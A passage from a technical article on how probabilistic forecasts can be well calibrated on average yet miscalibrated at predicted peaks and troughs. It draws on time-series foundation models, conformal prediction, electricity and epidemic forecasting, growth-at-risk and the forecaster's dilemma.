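The measure can miss conditional errors because the isotonic fit assumes that coverage never falls as the predicted value rises. In the utility's case, coverage falls from 96% to 84%, so isotonic regression would pool the two halves and detect no conditional error. The fault might still show up in the utility's 10% quantile. If the intervals are too narrow on both sides at peaks, too many outcomes fall below the 10% quantile there. The coverage of that quantile then rises with the predicted value, which the method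 can detect.

### Predicted pollution peaks and traffic jams

Small average errors can hide larger errors at peaks and troughs. The next table compares the fifth of forecasts with the lowest predicted quantiles and the fifth with the highest, and every figure should be 10%.

| Data and model | Below 10% quantile, lowest fifth | Below 10% quantile, highest fifth | Above 90% quantile, lowest fifth | Above 90% quantile, highest fifth |
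|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly air pollution, Moirai-Small | 2% | 26% | 12% | 9% |
| Five-minute traffic speeds, Chronos-T5-Small | 15% | 22% | 29% | 4% |
| Daily electricity, Moirai-Base | 8% | 17% | 14% | 5% |
| Weekly electricity, TiRex | 6% | 12% | 11% | 4% |

Moirai-Small's pooled error on the pollution data was only 1.5 points. But when it predicted a pollution peak, 26% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, instead of about 10%, so the peaks were often milder than forecast. In the traffic data, low speeds mean congestion. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion, 29% of speeds were above its 90% quantile, again instead of about 10%, so traffic often moved faster than forecast.

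In all four rows, high forecasts tend to be too high and low forecasts too low. The researchers picked these cases because their average errors were small and their conditioning gaps were significant, so the table doesn't show how common such large differences are.

Coverage can also depend on the time of day. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, Moirai-Small had a pooled error of 0.8 points and a by-step error of 9.8 points. Its coverage rose and fell with the hour it was forecasting, and errors of up to 38 points cancelled over the 48 hours of each forecast. They don't cancel for someone who needs the forecast for only one hour of the day.

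### Why an earlier study found such models well calibrated

Adler and colleagues tested five time-series foundation models on six data sets and concluded that the models were generally well calibrated. The models' errors were close to or below 5 points on every data set except one of patents, and lower than those of ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network the researchers trained on each data set.

The two studies' results agree where they measured the same thing. Both tested TiRex and Chronos-Bolt, and in the later study these models had pooled errors of 5.0 to 5.2 points. Adler and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion mainly because they averaged coverage over high and low predictions. On this measure, the utility's 90% quantile would have an error of zero.

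They looked at how calibration changed with the forecast step. On three of the data sets, errors stayed near or below 5 points even 64 steps ahead, so cancellation between steps was probably small there. But they didn't group forecasts by predicted value. They found no systematic over- or underconfidence, but only on average, and intervals that are too narrow at peaks can offset intervals that are too wide at troughs in that average.

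The choice of models also matters. The later study included Sundial, which Adler and colleagues did not test, and Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes.

### Electricity prices in the cheapest periods

*Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pratap, 2026) forecasts prices in an Indian market that auctions renewable electricity for each quarter-hour of the next day. Its model, Prod v1, combines many decision trees and predicts nine quantiles of the price. Over 257 days in 2026, the model's 80% intervals contained 81.2% of all 24,672 prices, but only 64.0% of the 464 prices below 1,000 rupees per megawatt-hour.

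These cheap periods make up less than 2% of the total, so they hardly affect the average. Without them, coverage would have been 81.5%.

However, the 17-point gap overstates the fault, because Pratap picked the periods by realised price, and even a correct forecast tends to have low coverage among the lowest outcomes. He presents the figure as a diagnostic, since nobody knows the realised prices when the forecast is made. Grouping the periods by predicted price or time of day would be a fair test.

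Prod v1 already corrects its forecasts using its errors over the last 30 days. Each day it calculates one adjustment for each quantile level and adds that same adjustment to all 96 quarter-hours of the next day, whether the forecast price is low or high.

### Why one correction for all forecasts isn't enough

Applying the same adjustment to every forecast can remove an error they all share, but not errors of opposite sign. The utility's average coverage is already right, so a correction based on average coverage would change nothing. If the utility raised every forecast by 144 megawatts, the exceedance rate at predicted peaks would fall to 10%, but at predicted troughs it would fall from 4% to about 1%, and the utility would pay for even more reserves it doesn't need. If it lowered every forecast by 134 megawatts, the exceedance rate at predicted troughs would rise to the correct 10%, but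 demand would exceed the forecast at 23% of predicted peaks.

Many recalibration methods relabel quantiles instead of adding a fixed amount. If only 90% of past outcomes stayed at or below a model's 94% quantile, the forecaster publishes that value as the 90% quantile from then on. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves three results about using the same relabeling for every forecast:

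- Some relabeling eliminates the pooled error, provided that pooled coverage has no jumps as the quantile level rises.
- No relabeling can reduce the by-step error below half of the original horizon gap.
- In some cases, every relabeling that eliminates the pooled error increases the conditional error, by up to almost 50 points.

The by-step error has a lower limit because relabeling moves coverage in the same direction at every step. If coverage is 95% for tomorrow and 85% for the day after, a higher quantile improves coverage for the second day but increases the excess on the first, or at best leaves it unchanged. The horizon gap is 5 points, so the by-step error can't fall below 2.5. The same reasoning applies to any fixed groups, such as summer and winter.

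The result about the conditional error is less alarming than it sounds, because the forecasts in the proof were nearly as wrong before relabeling. The proof uses two kinds of days with the same predicted median. Outcomes always fall below that median on one kind and almost always above it on the other. The measure groups days by their forecast, so it can't detect these errors until relabeling gives the two kinds different medians.

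### How much recalibration helped

The researchers fitted an isotonic relabeling to the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested it on the rest, using the 42 configurations with enough data. On average across the 14 models, the pooled error fell by 37%, the by-step error by 19% and the conditional error by 15%. The horizon gap grew by 24%, and the conditioning gap hardly changed.

Recalibration worked best for models whose errors were in the same direction everywhere. It removed 51% to 62% of the pooled error for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, compared with 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. On daily traffic speeds in Seattle, it raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%.

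It helped little in the two cases where errors cancel between high and low predictions. The conditioning gap fell from 4.1 to 3.8 points for the pollution forecasts and from 4.0 to 3.8 points for the five-minute traffic speeds. For the hourly traffic speeds, where errors cancel between hours of the day, the by-step error rose from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

Changes over time also limit the gains. The pooled error fell by 67% when the researchers chose the 20% at random, but by only 37% when they used the earliest forecasts, as a real forecaster would have to. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) reports a similar correction of Chronos-2 and two newer models, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2, based on at most 512 past observations per series. The average distance from 80% coverage fell from 8.4 to 3.4 points, but the paper notes that the correction does not guarantee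 future coverage if the model's reliability changes.

Recalibrating extreme quantiles requires data at those levels. An isotonic relabeling fitted only to levels from 10% to 90% increased the average coverage error at the 99% level from 5.3 to 10.6 percentage points, because it treats every level above 90% like the 90% level. When the researchers included the 99% level in the fit, the error fell to 1.7 points.

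Good average coverage may therefore be weak evidence of good coverage at peaks. In OpenSTEF's *Quantile Calibration*, a tutorial for energy forecasting software, isotonic recalibration raised the coverage of a 90% quantile from 84.7% to 87.8% over a week of electricity load. The tutorial doesn't check whether coverage improved equally at high and low loads.

### Correcting by group or by predicted value

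The utility could correct predicted peaks and troughs separately by lowering its forecasts by 134 megawatts in the lower half and raising them by 144 megawatts in the higher half. This would make coverage right in both halves.

This needs more data, because each group's correction is estimated from that group's data alone. With 36 predicted peaks in a year, the standard error of coverage for a 90% quantile is 5 percentage points even if the days are independent. Coverage can still vary within a group. If the utility corrects all summer days together, its forecasts may remain too low in heatwaves and too high in cool weeks.

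Correcting forecasts by their predicted value avoids choosing the groups by hand. The isotonic curve of a quantile reliability diagram gives a corrected value for each forecast. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) uses the flat stretches of an isotonic fit as groups and gives each group its own forecast distribution. This guarantees more than average coverage, but the forecasts may still be uninformative. If there is only one group, every case gets the long-run distribution, which is what the climatological forecaster issues.

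### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction corrects the forecasts of any model with a guarantee that holds even if the model is poor. For a 90% quantile, a simple version works as follows:

1. Set aside n past days that the model was not fitted to.
2. Subtract the forecast from the outcome on each of these days.
3. Sort the differences and take the one with rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
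4. Add this difference to every new forecast.

With 99 past days, this is the 90th smallest difference. If the new day is independent of the past days and comes from the same distribution, its difference is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 days. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past difference.

The guarantee applies only to average coverage. This version adds the same amount to every forecast, so it would leave the utility's forecasts almost unchanged. The average is also taken over all the past records the forecaster might have had. With a single record of 99 days, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 points.

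No method can guarantee the right coverage for every possible input without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for continuous inputs, such intervals would need infinite expected width. They also considered the weaker aim of 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of cases. They proved that this would require intervals almost as wide as 99.5% intervals for everyone, which would usually be far too wide.

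The forecaster can guarantee coverage for groups she chooses in advance. If the groups don't overlap, she can apply the four steps to each one separately, which is known as Mondrian conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) extends this to overlapping groups, such as summer days, weekends and predicted peaks. The basic method guarantees at least the nominal coverage in each group and limits the excess. With 1,000 past days, four groups and a 90% target, coverage in a group that makes up a fifth of days is between 90% and 92%. A randomised version gives exactly 90%.

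Small groups remain a problem at high quantile levels. The third step needs at least 9 past days in a group for a 90% quantile and 99 for a 99% quantile. If predicted peaks are a tenth of all days, collecting 99 of them takes 990 days, or nearly three years.

van der Laan and Alaa (2024), in *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction*, use the model's own prediction instead of fixed groups. Their method first recalibrates the prediction and then constructs an interval whose coverage is guaranteed for cases with the same recalibrated prediction. This is close to what a user of peak forecasts needs, but it doesn't guarantee coverage by season or by any other variable that the prediction leaves out.

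### Conformal methods for changing series

These guarantees assume that past and future cases come from the same distribution, which is often false for time series. Adaptive conformal inference, introduced in 2021, doesn't need this assumption. It widens the next interval after every miss and narrows it slightly after every hit. For a 90% interval, it lowers its working miss rate by 0.9γ after a miss and raises it by 0.1γ after a hit, where γ is a step size the user chooses.

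Sanchela and Anand (2026), in *Local Matters*, discuss what this rule can and can't guarantee. Whatever happens to the series, the share of misses over T periods differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + γ)/(γT).

If γ is 0.05, this is 5 points after a year of daily forecasts. If γ is 0.001, a value Sanchela and Anand use in their experiments, it is still 10 points after a year of hourly forecasts.

The bound doesn't apply to any particular week or to peaks. Engle and Manganelli's value-at-risk model uses much the same rule, and on the S&P 500 it failed their regression test despite having about the right number of exceedances. Sanchela and Anand simulated a series whose noise suddenly increased at several points. In the 180 periods after three of these increases, adaptive 90% intervals contained only 70% to 72% of outcomes.

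Sanchela and Anand's evidence from real data is weaker. In one example without the adaptive correction, 90% intervals for wind power contained 90.2% of outcomes over 1,000 hours but only 54.7% in certain 24-hour windows. But they selected those windows, and any long record has some days with low coverage.

They also report that adaptive intervals reached 90% coverage in 61% of 24-hour windows, averaged over nine energy data sets. Correct intervals with independent misses would reach it in 56% of windows, because at least 22 of the 24 outcomes must fall inside. The size of the shortfall is better evidence of a problem. It averaged about 4 percentage points, counting windows that reached 90% as zero, compared with 2.5 points expected by chance.

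Sanchela and Anand's method gives more weight to misses during bad spells, and it raised the share of successful windows to 72%. But it also widened the intervals, which raised overall coverage to about 93%. With that coverage and independent misses, about 74% of windows would succeed, so the extra width alone may explain the higher share.

A forecaster could apply the adaptive rule to predicted peaks alone, so that the long-run guarantee covers them. But T would then count only the peaks. With 36 peaks a year and γ at 0.05, the bound would take ten years to fall to 5 points.

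## Why is accuracy different at peaks and at troughs?

Forecast errors are often larger at peaks than at troughs, but that alone doesn't show that the forecasts are worse there. Even a forecaster who knows the true distribution of tomorrow's demand can't know exactly what demand will be. If the distribution is wider at peaks, her errors will tend to be larger there too.

### The loss of a perfect forecast

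When the forecast q is the true τ quantile, F(q) = τ and the expected pinball loss simplifies to

τ × E[Y] − E[Y × 1{Y ≤ q}],

where Y is the outcome and 1{Y ≤ q} is 1 if the outcome is at or below q and 0 otherwise. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this equals σ × φ(z), where z is the number of standard deviations from the mean to the quantile and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. For the 90% quantile, z is 1.28 and the loss is about 0.1755σ. If σ triples from 100 megawatts at a trough to 300 at a peak, the loss of a perfect forecast triples from 18 to 53 megawatts, and demand still exceeds the forecast on exactly 10% of days in both.

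Comparing losses can be misleading, as it is for the utility from the previous section, which adds 500 megawatts to its median forecast every day.

| | Predicted troughs | Predicted peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance rate with the 500 MW margin | 4% | 16% |
| Expected loss with the 500 MW margin | 55 MW | 92 MW |
| Expected loss with the correct margins | 50 MW | 88 MW |

The loss is about 38 megawatts higher at peaks than at troughs. This gap would be the same if the utility used the correct margins, so all of it comes from the wider spread of demand at peaks. Miscalibration adds only 4 or 5 megawatts to the loss in each half, although it makes exceedances four times as frequent at peaks.

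Coverage within each group is a better guide, because a perfect forecast has the right coverage however wide the distribution is. Forecasters can also compare their loss with the loss their own distributions imply. If the utility states a standard deviation of 503 megawatts at predicted peaks, it should expect an average loss of 88 megawatts there. An average loss of 150 megawatts over many peaks would mean that its distributions were wrong, and the difficulty of predicting peaks wouldn't explain the excess.

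How much error is unavoidable depends on what the forecaster could have known. A better temperature forecast would reduce σ, which would lower the loss of even the best possible demand forecast.

### Spread that grows with the level

In many series, the spread grows with the level. If cases of a disease occur independently at a known rate, their standard deviation is the square root of their mean, so it is 10 when the mean is 100 and 100 when the mean is 10,000. In an epidemic it usually grows faster, because the growth rate is uncertain and multiplies the current level. If next week's growth factor has a standard deviation of 0.2, the forecast has a standard deviation of 200 cases when there are 1,000 cases now and 2,000 when there are 10,000. (Scoring the logarithms of cases removes much of this effect.)

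In recent influenza seasons in the United States, the forecasts' loss rose but their calibration did not worsen. Weekly hospital admissions peaked at over 50,000 in 2024–25, compared with less than 25,000 the season before, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts from the FluSight project in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*. In FluSight, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combines forecasts from about 30 teams into an ensemble. The baseline in the table predicts that admissions will stay at last week's level.

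| National forecasts | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| WIS of the ensemble | 1,804 | 2,828 |
| WIS of the baseline | 2,454 | 5,025 |
| Skill relative to the baseline | 26% | 44% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 90.7% | 91.7% |

The ensemble's WIS was 57% higher in 2024–25, yet its coverage was about the same and its skill was much better. There were fewer than 90 national forecasts in each season, many of them overlapping, but the state forecasts show the same pattern. Their WIS rose from 43 to 75, while their coverage fell only from 92.1% to 91.4%.

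### A floor at zero

Counts can't fall below zero, which limits errors at troughs. A forecast of three cases can be at most three too high.

Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, evaluated about 100,000 forecasts of daily cases in Australia's eight states and territories from July 2020 to December 2022. Nearly half of the days forecast had no reported cases. Three of the four teams used models that simulate transmission. In long runs of days without cases, these models had median skill scores of 0.75 to 0.97 relative to the ensemble of all teams. On other days, their median scores were −0.07 to −0.19. A model that simulates transmission can predict zero with confidence when almost nobody is infected, but its accuracy then is little evidence of how it will do in an outbreak. Moss and colleagues therefore compared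 the teams on days with at least one case.

The floor also means that when cases are at zero, any surprise must be an increase. Suppose a region has no cases and a 5% chance of an outbreak that brings 40 next week. The correct median and 90% quantile are both zero. A forecaster who reports these will have a small average loss, but the forecasts won't warn a hospital of the possible outbreak. To show that risk, the forecaster would need to report a higher quantile, such as 99%.

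### Turning points

Many models extend the latest trend. Suppose a region has 1,000 weekly cases, growing by 50% a week. If the trend continues, there will be about 5,060 weekly cases in four weeks. If growth stops at once, a forecast that extended the trend will be about five times the actual number. At the start of a wave, a forecaster who extends a flat trend makes the opposite error, predicting 1,000 cases when the outcome is 5,060.

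The Australian ensemble's forecasts were more often too low than too high when issued two to four weeks before a peak, and tended to be too high when issued from one week before the peak to one week after it. The predicted peaks were often substantially larger than the real ones, though many of the real peaks still fell inside the wide prediction intervals. The exception was the first Omicron wave in early 2022, when the forecasts were overconfident and put the peaks about two weeks too late. Two teams tried different assumptions about immunity and the share of infections that testing finds. When they fitted the adjusted models to the data, other parameters shifted to compensate, and the forecasts changed little.

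An experiment in England gives more direct evidence that extending the trend makes forecasts worse at peaks. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, reran five models of influenza admissions for every week of the season and scored every combination of three. Around the peak, a model whose forecasts follow roughly exponential growth worsened the combinations more than any other model did. Models that predict a flat line or a return towards the average did well. A flat forecast suits the peak because admissions are briefly flat there, not because the model can identify a peak.

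*A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) tested three models just before a sharp increase in transmission, and none of them anticipated it. The paper concludes that no model can reliably anticipate such a turning point without early signals in the data.

Such signals sometimes exist outside the series being forecast. On 11 June 2022, the Australian forecasts showed cases falling everywhere, in line with the latest counts. Five days later, the researchers received genomic data from New South Wales and used them to estimate how much faster a new variant, Omicron BA.5, was spreading than its predecessors. Their next forecasts showed cases rising, although reported cases had not yet increased. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July.

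Learning the typical shape of a season may also help. Influpaint, an AI model described in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, generates whole influenza seasons and fills in the part that hasn't happened yet. Its forecasts often bend downward near the seasonal maximum. In 2024–25, its best version had a total WIS 19% lower than the FluSight ensemble's, but the comparison favors Influpaint because its forecasts were retrospective.

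### Few peaks to learn from

A year of hourly electricity demand has 8,760 observations, but the highest 1% may come from only three or four heatwaves. Yu and Tang (2025), in *Prediction of the Conditional Probability Densities of Time Interval Extrema*, argue that models fitted to all observations favor accuracy on ordinary ones, because these far outnumber the extremes. They instead fit only the peaks, using a distribution designed for extreme values. In their case study of scheduling power generation a day ahead, this reduced the total capacity committed over the year by 38% compared with the industry's method, while meeting the same risk requirement.

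Forecasts may get much worse at a peak with little change in the overall loss. Zhao, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *TAT*, forecast weekly demand at a large online retailer, where the biggest peaks come from sales events. The retailer knows the dates in advance, but the model was trained on only four years of data, so each annual event appeared about four times per product. Their neural network has a component that aligns past demand with the calendar of promotions. Removing it raised the pinball loss of the 90% quantile by about 40% at one major event but changed the overall loss little, so a developer who looked only at the overall loss might have discarded the component.

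The complete model's advantage was also concentrated at the event. In the region with the sharper peaks, its 90% quantile loss was 19% lower than the best competing model's at the event and 2% lower over all weeks.

### Small timing errors on steep slopes

A forecast with the right shape and height can still be badly wrong if it is early or late. The resulting error is roughly the slope of the series multiplied by the timing error, so it is largest where the series is steepest and smallest at the peak.

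Suppose weekly cases follow a bell curve with a peak of 10,000 and a standard deviation of three weeks, and a forecaster predicts the same curve shifted one week later.

| Week | Cases | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the peak | 6,065 | 4,111 | 1,954 too low |
| Peak | 10,000 | 9,460 | 540 too low |
| Three weeks after the peak | 6,065 | 8,007 | 1,942 too high |

The error on either slope is more than three times the error at the peak, even though cases are 39% lower on the slopes. A forecaster who is unsure about the timing should therefore widen her intervals most on the slopes. If she sets their width only by the number of cases, they will be too narrow where cases are changing fastest.

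### Height or rapid change? The US COVID-19 forecasts

Values are high at peaks, but they also change rapidly in the surrounding weeks, so a raw comparison of losses can't separate the effect of high values from the effect of rapid change. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) separates these effects. It evaluates 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead, that 24 teams submitted to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub between July 2020 and December 2021. About 97% of these were for counties, but the comparison of epidemic phases uses only the forecasts for the 50 states and Washington, DC.

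Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks by the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. The phases were

- increasing, if the reproduction number was above 1 with 90% probability,
- decreasing, if it was below 1 with 90% probability,
- peak, for weeks between an increasing and a decreasing phase, and
- nadir, for weeks between a decreasing and an increasing phase.

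A brief dip or rise within a longer phase didn't count as a new one.

Every model's unadjusted WIS was relatively high in December 2020 and January 2021, when cases were high, and low in June 2021. To remove the effect of case numbers, Lopez and colleagues fitted a regression for each team that related the WIS to the phase, how many weeks ahead the forecast was, and the number of reported cases. They then estimated the WIS in each phase for the same number of cases.

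| Phase | WIS at the same number of cases | Coverage of 95% intervals | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | worst for most teams | mostly too low, under 50% in three waves | too low |
| Peak | better | mostly too low | too low for most teams, too high for several |
| Decreasing | second worst for most teams | mostly too low | too high |
| Nadir | better | highest for nearly all teams | often predicted a further fall |

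At the same number of cases, most models were more accurate at peaks than while cases were rising or falling. The errors therefore came mainly from rapid change rather than high case counts. Forecasts were also usually too low during the rise and too high during the fall, as they would be if they lagged behind the actual cases.

Coverage during growth fell below 50% in three waves, those of winter 2020, Delta and Omicron. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts had coverage this low. For a normal forecast distribution, a 95% interval that covers only half of outcomes is about a third as wide as it should be if its center is right, or off-center by about two standard deviations if its width is right. A wide true distribution can't explain such low coverage, because a perfect forecaster would have given wider intervals too.

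Part of the shortfall may come from sorting weeks into phases by what happened, which would make even correct forecasts look somewhat too low in increasing weeks. But correct forecasts would make up for this with coverage above 95% at other times, whereas most teams' coverage was also too low at peaks and during declines. Only one model covered at least 90% of outcomes at the national, state and county levels.

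Comparison with the baseline suggests that most teams were overconfident when cases were rising or falling quickly. The baseline always predicts no change, which is wrong by definition in these phases, yet it beat most teams in both. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider intervals. Most teams would probably have scored better in those weeks if they had kept their medians and widened their intervals.

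Two models, the hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1, beat the baseline's average in every phase. LNQ-ens1 also had close to the right coverage in all four phases, but its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before Delta and Omicron. In December 2021, reported cases in most places fell outside the ensemble's 95% intervals at every horizon, and the CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts.

Most US teams predicted peaks too low, but the Australian ensemble often predicted them too high. This apparent conflict may partly come from how the researchers grouped the forecasts. Lopez and colleagues grouped them by the week being predicted, while Moss and colleagues measured bias by the date of issue. A forecast issued during the rise can be too low for the peak week, and one issued at the peak can be too high for the weeks after it.

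### Influenza in the United States and England

Rapid change also hurt the FluSight ensemble in 2022–23, when influenza arrived early and weekly admissions rose to 26,600 by early December. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, report the coverage of its 95% intervals for the states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico:

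| Season and horizon | Whole season | Worst week |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, one week ahead | 89% | 75% |
| 2021–22, four weeks ahead | 83% | 62% |
| 2022–23, one week ahead | 86% | 29% |
| 2022–23, four weeks ahead | 78% | 15% |

One-week-ahead forecasts in 2022–23 were worst in late November, while admissions were still climbing. The ensemble had its lowest WIS in May, when there was little influenza. Because the states shared one early surge, the 29% reflects something closer to one large surprise than to dozens of separate failures. Mathis and colleagues also suggest that calibration was poor partly because comparable past data was lacking. Most US hospitals had been required to report influenza admissions only since February 2022.

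Giving more weight to models that have recently done well can help during a rise. Frutos and colleagues found that in early 2025, an ensemble weighted by the previous two weeks' performance predicted more admissions than the ordinary ensemble and was closer to the truth. Its national WIS over the season was 20% lower than the ordinary ensemble's. But no weighting method was best in all three seasons they studied, and in 2022–23 the same method more than doubled the national WIS.

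The UK Health Security Agency issued weekly forecasts of hospital admissions in England for the next 14 days. Kennedy and colleagues report that the WIS for influenza rose until the peak in late December 2024 and then fell. The forecasts were very uncertain around the peak. They were not overconfident on the whole, since over the season the 90% intervals covered close to 90% of outcomes and the 50% intervals often covered more than half. We would expect this pattern if much of the extra loss at the peak was unavoidable. Coverage dropped in mid-November, when admissions began to rise earlier than expected.

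The English evidence is weakest at the peak because the agency paused its forecasts over Christmas, when influenza was peaking. The coverage figures also describe the whole season, not just the peak.

Intervals can also be too wide. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that forecasts at the country's 2025 influenza peak were somewhat too high and had very wide intervals. Over the season, the 95% intervals contained 99.5% of case counts and 97.7% of hospitalisation counts.

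### Economic growth, where the low end is harder

In some series, the low end is harder to forecast. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), in *Vulnerable Growth*, studied how the distribution of future economic growth depends on current economic and financial conditions, and found that its lower quantiles vary with financial conditions while its upper quantiles are stable. Economists call the low quantile "growth-at-risk", by analogy with a bank's value-at-risk.

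The explanation, which the researchers also gave in a post for Liberty Street Economics (2018), the New York Fed's blog, is that tighter financial conditions come with both lower average growth and higher volatility. At the upper end, the two effects roughly cancel. At the lower end, they add up. Suppose growth is normally distributed and tighter credit lowers its mean from 3% to 1.5% and raises its standard deviation from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points:

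| | Mean | 5% quantile | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 3.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Tight conditions | 1.5% | −2.4% | 5.4% |

The 5% quantile is harder to forecast than the 95% quantile because it moves with financial conditions, and the forecaster has to know when it will move. A forecaster who ignores those conditions can issue almost the same 95% quantile every year and be right, but if she does the same with the 5% quantile, she will be about three points too high when credit is tight. The wider spread of outcomes doesn't itself explain this difference, because it raises the loss of a perfect forecast equally at both ends, from 0.15 to 0.25 percentage points.

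Whether anyone can know this in time is disputed. Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) examined how well financial variables predict the distribution of growth and concluded that they "have very limited predictive power", as quoted in Brookings' summary of the paper, *When is Growth at Risk*. If so, the lower quantiles may well have moved in the past, but forecasters would gain little from trying to follow them. Official institutions still use the method. For example, the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, describes its country-level growth-at-risk model in *Assessing macro-financial risks* (2026).

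The dispute is hard to settle by checking coverage, because severe downturns are rare. *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* (2025) tests year-ahead forecasts of US growth over 488 quarters, from 1895 to 2016. Even over that span, growth should fall below a correct 5% quantile in only about 24 quarters. If the quarters were independent, any number from about 15 to 34 would be consistent with a correct forecast. The true range is wider, because the forecasts are made every quarter and the years they cover overlap.

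## Does missing the highest observed values show that a forecast is biased?

Even a perfect forecaster tends to be too low on the days with the highest demand, because these include many on which demand was higher than anyone could have known in advance. People often look up these days after a heatwave and find that the forecasts were too low on most of them, but this doesn't show that the forecasts are biased.

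### How a perfect forecaster does on the highest days

The informed forecaster from the earlier sections, who knows μ and issues N(μ, 1), is perfect in this sense. The outcome differs from μ only by noise that nobody can predict, and it exceeds her 90% quantile, μ + 1.28, on 10% of days.

An outcome can be high because μ was high or because the surprise was high. The two have the same variance, so on average each contributes half of the outcome. Given an outcome y, μ follows a normal distribution with mean y/2 and variance 1/2. Her forecast mean therefore averaged 1 on days when the outcome was 2.

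The outcome exceeds her 90% quantile when μ is below y − 1.28. Given y, the probability of this is

Φ(√2 × (y/2 − 1.28)),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It is 3.5% for an outcome of 0, 35% for an outcome of 2 and 62% for an outcome of 3. Over all days with outcomes above 2, the average outcome is 2.64, her average forecast mean is 1.32, and the outcome exceeds her 90% quantile 52% of the time. On the single highest day of a year, it does so about 85% of the time.

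The pattern reverses in troughs. Among outcomes below −2, 52% fall below her 10% quantile and almost none exceed her 90% quantile. The same effect lowers coverage among the lowest electricity prices in Pratap's study of the Indian market.

The next table compares days selected by outcome with days selected by her forecast. If a grouping is a fair test of her forecasts, all its figures in the last two columns should be 10%.

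| Days | Share of all days | Above the 90% quantile | Below the 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome above 2 | 8% | 52% | 0% |
| Outcome from −2 to 2 | 84% | 7% | 7% |
| Outcome below −2 | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| Forecast mean above 1.41 | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Forecast mean below −1.41 | 8% | 10% | 10% |

Grouping by the forecast brings the rate back to 10% because the surprise is independent of everything the forecaster knew when she issued the forecast. Her highest forecasts therefore get the same mix of surprises as her lowest ones.

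Correcting the apparent bias would make her forecasts worse. If a manager insisted that her 90% quantile cover 90% of the outcomes above 2, she would have to raise every forecast by about 1.02. Outcomes would then exceed the quantile on only 1% of all days, and her expected pinball loss would rise by a third, from 0.176 to 0.233.

The size of the effect depends on how predictable the series is. If the forecaster can predict 90% of the variance, outcomes two standard deviations above the long-run average exceed her 90% quantile 25% of the time. The figure rises to 57% if she can predict half of the variance, and to 97% if she can predict only a tenth.

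### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) write in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that when people judge forecasters only on disasters, a skillful forecaster will often look bad and "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Their examples include the attention that newspapers paid to economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis, and the trial of Italian seismologists for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

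In their simulation, the outcome again consists of a knowable part μ and a surprise, but μ accounts for only a third of the variance. There are three forecasters. The perfect forecaster issues the correct distribution given μ. The unconditional forecaster corresponds to the climatological forecaster of the earlier sections. The extremist knows μ but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table shows the average CRPS and the average absolute error of the central forecast, both over all 10,000 cases and over only the highest 5% of outcomes. Lower is better.

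| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% | Absolute error, all cases | Absolute error, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist does best on the highest outcomes despite being by far the worst forecaster overall. Those outcomes average 2.06, but the perfect forecaster's forecasts for them average only 0.69, a third as much, because μ accounts for a third of the variance. Her forecasts are 1.37 too low on average, while the extremist's are only 1.13 too high. When Lerch and colleagues made μ account for most of the variance, the perfect forecaster did best on the highest outcomes too. The dilemma is therefore worst for events that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes and recessions.

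A forecaster who expects to be judged this way has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the informed forecaster learns that only days with outcomes above 2 will count towards her pinball loss. On a day when μ is 0, her honest 90% quantile is 1.28, and the outcome has a 2.3% chance of being above 2. But if it isn't above 2, nobody will score her forecast. She should therefore report the value that 90% of outcomes above 2 would stay at or below, which is 2.84. By the same reasoning, she should forecast more than 2 every day, however mild the weather. (There are proper ways to give extremes more weight, which a later section explains.)

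### Growth and inflation in the United States

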